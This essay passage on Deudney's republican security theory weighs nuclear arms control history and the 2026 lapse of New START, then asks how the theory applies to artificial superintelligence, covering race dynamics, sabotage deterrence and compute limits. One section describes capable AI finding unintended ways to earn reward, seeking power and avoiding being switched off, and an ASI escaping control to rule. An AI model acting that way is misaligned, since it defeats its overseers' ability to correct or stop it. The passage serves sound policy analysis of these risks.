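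Craig's main historical evidence is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control just after the Second World War. In early 1946 a group led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal wrote a plan for the US State Department. Under the plan, international bodies would inspect and regulate atomic work everywhere, and the United States would gradually transfer its materials, plants and knowledge to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the plan, explained it to the public that June. In a passage quoted in Bunk's *Power / Retrieval*, he accepted that permanent peace would require world government.

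The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, most of them from the West, while the United States still had its bombs. Craig says Stalin would never have agreed. But the Americans did not trust the plan either, especially after news of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946. President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a revised version. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would hand over nothing until a complete inspection system was working, and no country could veto Security Council punishment for a secret atomic project. The Soviet Union had such a project, and Stalin knew the Americans knew about it, so accepting the plan would have exposed his country to punishment he could not block. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of the year. Craig also cites the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who held that even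 a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough.

This is strong evidence that governments care who controls the inspectors, but much weaker evidence for a world state. A world state would also need to find every hidden bomb, using much the same inspectors. A government that would not accept a 99 per cent guarantee before disarming would be unlikely to hand its whole arsenal to a new authority on the same terms. Craig replies that the great powers must compromise because they all face destruction, but Deudney can make the same argument for his own proposal, which requires less compromise.

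The situation in 1946 was also unusually lopsided, because only one side had the bomb. In 1987, before the Cold War was over, the United States and the Soviet Union were both heavily armed, yet they agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. However, each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection, but not that they would accept it while giving up all their nuclear weapons.

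### Deudney's reply

Deudney answered in his 2019 article "Going Critical". According to *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), Deudney argues that all states, whatever their ideology, want above all to survive, and that they are far more likely to agree to verified mutual reductions than to create a central world body with decisive military power. The comparison seems right. His argument also partly answers the charge about American rule, because the members of his union need to share an interest in survival, not a liberal creed. Identical sites and mutual monitoring would give the United States less control than the Baruch Plan would have.

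But a stronger version of the charge is that whole earth security would favour countries with strong conventional forces, because it is meant to regulate only the most destructive weapons. A country with weak conventional forces may want nuclear weapons to offset a stronger rival's army and air force. If Russia, Pakistan or North Korea gave them up, the balance would shift towards the United States or India even if no American ran the union. Deudney's appeal to survival does not settle this, since a government may think it needs nuclear weapons to survive. It also leaves open who would act against a great power that had broken the rules.

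Lewis-Jones complains that neither Craig nor Deudney explains why governments that recognise the danger have not acted on it. He argues that deterrence has become a routine that supports nuclear states' sense of who they are, so they cling to it even when it makes them less safe. He may be partly right, but fear of attack also explains a lot. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it.

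The international lawyer Richard Falk criticizes Deudney from the opposite direction. He thinks some arms control measures may be prudent in themselves but are likely to lead away from a transformation of the nuclear order, whereas Deudney puts shallow and deep arms control on one continuum, with each step preparing the next. The record so far fits Falk's view at least as well, because the large reductions after the Cold War made the arsenals cheaper and less alarming without making any major nuclear power ready to give them up. *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* (Beardsworth, Behr and Luke 2019), the editorial to the journal issue that carried Craig's and Deudney's articles, allows for the bleaker possibility that nobody can govern nuclear weapons at all.

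### Arms control in late 2026

Deudney's approach relies on ever deeper arms control, but states are now moving the other way. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026, though inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Shortly after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a replacement.

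The six months passed without a new agreement. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that the two sides had no dialogue in August. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

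*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev first made that statement together in 1985, two years before they signed their missile treaty. The leaders of five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is therefore fair to ask whether the Shenzhen meeting is, in the words of an Arms Control Association title, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

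Deudney thinks arms control declined because governments abandoned it rather than because it failed. Reviving New START would still fall far short of his programme, since that treaty counted deployed warheads and their launchers, while he wants to begin with an inventory of all fissile material. He thinks countries without nuclear weapons could begin the education and ceremonies among themselves and then press the nuclear states to join. He used to expect that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into larger reforms, but by 2016 he thought it might lead to more arms racing and further nuclear use.

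## Does the argument carry over to AI?

Deudney has applied his theory to AI. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), he and Devanshu Singh treat the control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a matter of public safety and republican constitutionalism. They write that an ASI "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the article, among other works, for the view that whoever reaches superintelligence first might take over the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites it when arguing that ASI may be incompatible with democratic institutions. Both claims are about hierarchy, because whoever holds an ASI might have power over every other state and over their own fellow citizens.

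Few other writers on AI cite Deudney, though many compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover early plans for international control, deterrence and arms races, treaties and agencies, and domestic safety regulation. Some of their conclusions are close to Deudney's, but this does not show that he influenced them.

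### One-sided vulnerability

Nuclear weapons let each side destroy the other. The AI systems of 2026 do not do this by themselves, though they help attackers break into computers, and some analysts fear that AI could help people invent biological weapons. The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons rests mostly on artificial superintelligence (ASI). Rendall and colleagues report the worry that a state with an ASI could leave a rival unable to retaliate, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

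Deudney holds that nuclear weapons ended conquest as a way of forming a world government. An artificial superintelligence that disarmed every other nuclear power would make conquest possible again, and a world state could be formed without anyone having agreed to it. There would be vulnerability without interdependence, because only one side could do the harm.

Before then, rivals would live through a period much more like the nuclear case. Suppose one of the two families in the valley learns that the other is making armour that no bullet can pierce. Nobody is in immediate danger, but once the armour is finished it will be too late to act, so the family without it has a reason to attack the workshop now.

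Katzke and Futerman base their argument about war on this kind of fear, without drawing on Deudney. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to ASI. The first is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, China or Russia would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that the war would stay limited.

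They consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not grasp what ASI could do, but then there would be no race. It might hide the project, but a project of that size needs buildings, electricity and staff that foreign intelligence services would notice. Or its rivals might choose not to attack because they expected to win the race, but in a race that close, the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage adds to the problem, because the leader gains little by racing if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot.

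Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that ASI would give a decisive advantage, and this assumption is the weak point. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even an ASI would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss ASI as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and an unfounded fear of being disarmed could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

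Premise 2 is therefore much less secure for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nobody can judge how dangerous a machine will be before it exists. Rendall and colleagues quote the line about gods to make a similar point, comparing speculation about whether an ASI could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means nobody can say with confidence that ASI would make violence interdependence intense.

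The claim that the whole planet is exposed has better support, because it does not depend on a hostile state. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that a gap in one country's regulation could become a global risk, since AI technology crosses borders. Like nuclear winter, an accident with a sufficiently capable system would reach people whose governments had no part in it.

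### A general technology that is hard to count

Deudney's union would regulate only the most destructive capabilities. This is easier with nuclear bombs, which have almost no civilian use, than with AI, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design a pathogen.

Katzke and Futerman answer with a theory from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They argue that agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspectors must look at so much that they learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think ASI meets both, because developing it would take the very largest data centres, which are easy to tell apart from ordinary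 ones, and no economy depends on it yet.

The companies with the largest data centres use them to train general models for paying customers, and the training run that produced an ASI might look much like the run for an ordinary commercial product. If so, a treaty against ASI would have to limit the most valuable part of the civilian AI industry.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, which is a well-known way for wars to start. Deudney's inventory of fissile material has its own problems, as the missing American plutonium shows, but stolen plutonium is at least gone from the store, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, without removing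 the original.

### The machine or its owners as ruler

A nuclear warhead cannot govern, but Rendall and colleagues argue that an ASI beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch", so an analysis that considers only states leaves out the worst case. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. An ASI that had picked up the wrong goals would have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off, because both would help with almost any goal. How likely this is remains controversial. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

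Katzke and Futerman add that the conditions that would give states a reason to race also make loss of control more likely. An ASI would give one state a decisive advantage only if its capabilities improved too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene. Methods for controlling it would then have to improve just as fast, while the race drew researchers away from working on them.

Katzke and Futerman do draw on Deudney and Singh to argue that even an ASI that obeyed its owners would be dangerous at home. The people in charge of it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies, which would make a coup far easier. Republican institutions have bounded despots before, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that bounds on something as powerful as an ASI would be effective, and the best outcome might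 be an enlightened despotism.

The founders of the American union relied on state militias as a counterweight to a federal army. More generally, a ruler who ignores the courts needs soldiers and officials who will ignore them too, but a ruler with an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might not need their cooperation. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the ASI itself would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. This would move the republican check on the ruler's power from institutions into the machine, and it would work only if engineers could build such a machine and citizens could confirm that they had.

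Republican security theory is most useful here because the usual argument for winning the race treats the winning country as a single actor and ignores who inside it would hold the power. But the theory relies on negarchy, which works when the parties can block one another. Nobody has explained how negarchy could bind a party far more capable than all the others combined, so anyone applying the theory would have to act before an ASI existed.

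### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also begins with states that have no authority above them and fear one another's strength, but it looks for safety in deterrence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain dominance through ASI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and states that expected this would be discouraged from trying. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the means as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that great powers would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right stabilising measures are needed.

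Deterrence by threat of sabotage counts as reform in Deudney's scheme, since it leaves anarchy in place and tries to make it safer. It is harder than Waltz's nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to respond to an unmistakable attack. A state that threatens sabotage has to act before the harm, on its own estimate of how close a rival is to ASI. If it strikes too early, it starts a war over a commercial data centre, and if it strikes too late, the strike achieves nothing. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. A state that bombed a nuclear power's data centres would be relying on that power not to reply with nuclear weapons. Deudney's reasons for doubting nuclear deterrence therefore apply more strongly to deterrence by sabotage.

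Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of sabotage gives states a reason to agree not to build ASI at all. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + *q*. The state should therefore hold back if *q* is above one in nine, so even very poor inspection could be enough to keep both states from racing.

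The result depends heavily on the scores, and in particular on whether leaders think losing the race is worse than a race that both sides run. On the realist view that the two authors adopt, being at a rival's mercy is a worst-case outcome. If it scores −50 instead of 0, a state must be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. But if a race by both sides would probably end in war or an uncontrolled ASI, that should score −50 too, and then holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will do the same.

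The authors give an example of how leaders could make a choice that is rational for their country but wrong for humanity. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance that its own ASI would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. China's ASI would either escape control or leave China dominant. If the US government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build the ASI. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one from 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision. Deudney has this kind of bargain between states seeking to survive in mind for nuclear weapons.

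Others doubt that states will get that far. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection published by RAND, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. It proposes newer arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. According to Hatz, the analyst Benjamin Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. If he is right, an early agreement on ASI may be hard to reach. A government that hopes to become invulnerable has less reason to accept limits, and its rivals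 may see any treaty that preserves its lead as another Baruch Plan.

### Compute as fissile material

In proposals for AI, the usual counterpart to fissile material is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Advanced chips are physical and expensive, and few factories can make them, many of which are in Taiwan. A large data centre is visible from space. Hatz describes a plan called "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", in which countries would regulate their most capable AI, share its benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that did not join. This would give a club of advanced states control over everyone else, a problem that critics of the nuclear regime will recognise.

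*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to mutual restraint. It proposes that states use chip-based guarantees to assure one another that their AI projects will not upset the balance of power or undermine others' nuclear deterrents. Deudney's identical, mutually monitored storage sites have a similar purpose. But an inspector at a storage site needs to know only whether someone is assembling a bomb, whereas a guarantee about the balance of power requires someone to define that balance.

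The larger difficulty is that algorithms improve. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb of a given design, and designers have reduced the amount since 1945, but not a hundredfold. Developers have made much larger reductions in the compute needed to train an equivalent AI model. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* reports an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall must come from cheaper and faster chips, so it overstates the gain from better algorithms. But if algorithms became only three times as efficient each year, developers could match a training run of 10^26 operations with about 10^24 four years later.

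President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above a general threshold of 10^26 operations. A treaty with a fixed compute limit would allow increasingly capable models as algorithms improved.

Researchers still need compute to test new algorithms, so a limit on chips might slow the improvements that would later let developers get around the limit, but it would not stop them. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a note that much better algorithms would make an ASI agreement harder to enforce, and Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to develop ASI on widely available hardware.

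Improving algorithms create a problem that Deudney does not face with plutonium. Inspectors could guard the world's small stock of fissile material without interfering with ordinary life. A limit on compute would stop working as algorithms improved unless members of an AI union kept lowering it, and they would then eventually have to monitor ordinary data centres and perhaps private computers. A regime that started as a narrow restraint could thus grow into the kind of hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid.

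### Buying time

Deudney describes the common aim of all nuclear arms control, shallow or deep, as "lengthening the fuse". Virtual arsenals would do this by making a leader wait for a weapon. AI could shorten the fuse if governments let machines decide on launches, a possibility Deudney feared in 1983. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that the leaders of China and the United States have agreed to keep nuclear use under human control. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would follow such a rule, since the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation.

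Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed another way to gain time. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety while AI systems were improving very fast. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. His proposal resembles Deudney's fuse only in seeking more time.

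Deudney's delay would apply to every member at once, whereas Aschenbrenner's depends on one country staying ahead. Spies could erase that lead by stealing the research before the safety work was done. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war. They add that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Deudney's delay would also come before any member of the union had rebuilt a bomb, whereas a country that slows down in the middle of rapid AI progress already has a powerful system that could cause harm.

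Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail. No country gains when a rival loses control of an ASI, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But according to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

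The Trump administration has criticised AI regulation, arguing that the United States might fall behind its competitors. A reciprocal agreement with China would address that worry better than a national law that slows only American companies.

ControlAI, a campaign group, doubts that a ban on new data centres would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) for long. It argues that companies would instead invest in better algorithms and run them in their existing data centres, so it wants governments to prohibit ASI itself. That would address the danger directly, but inspectors would need a way to recognise an ASI project before it succeeded.
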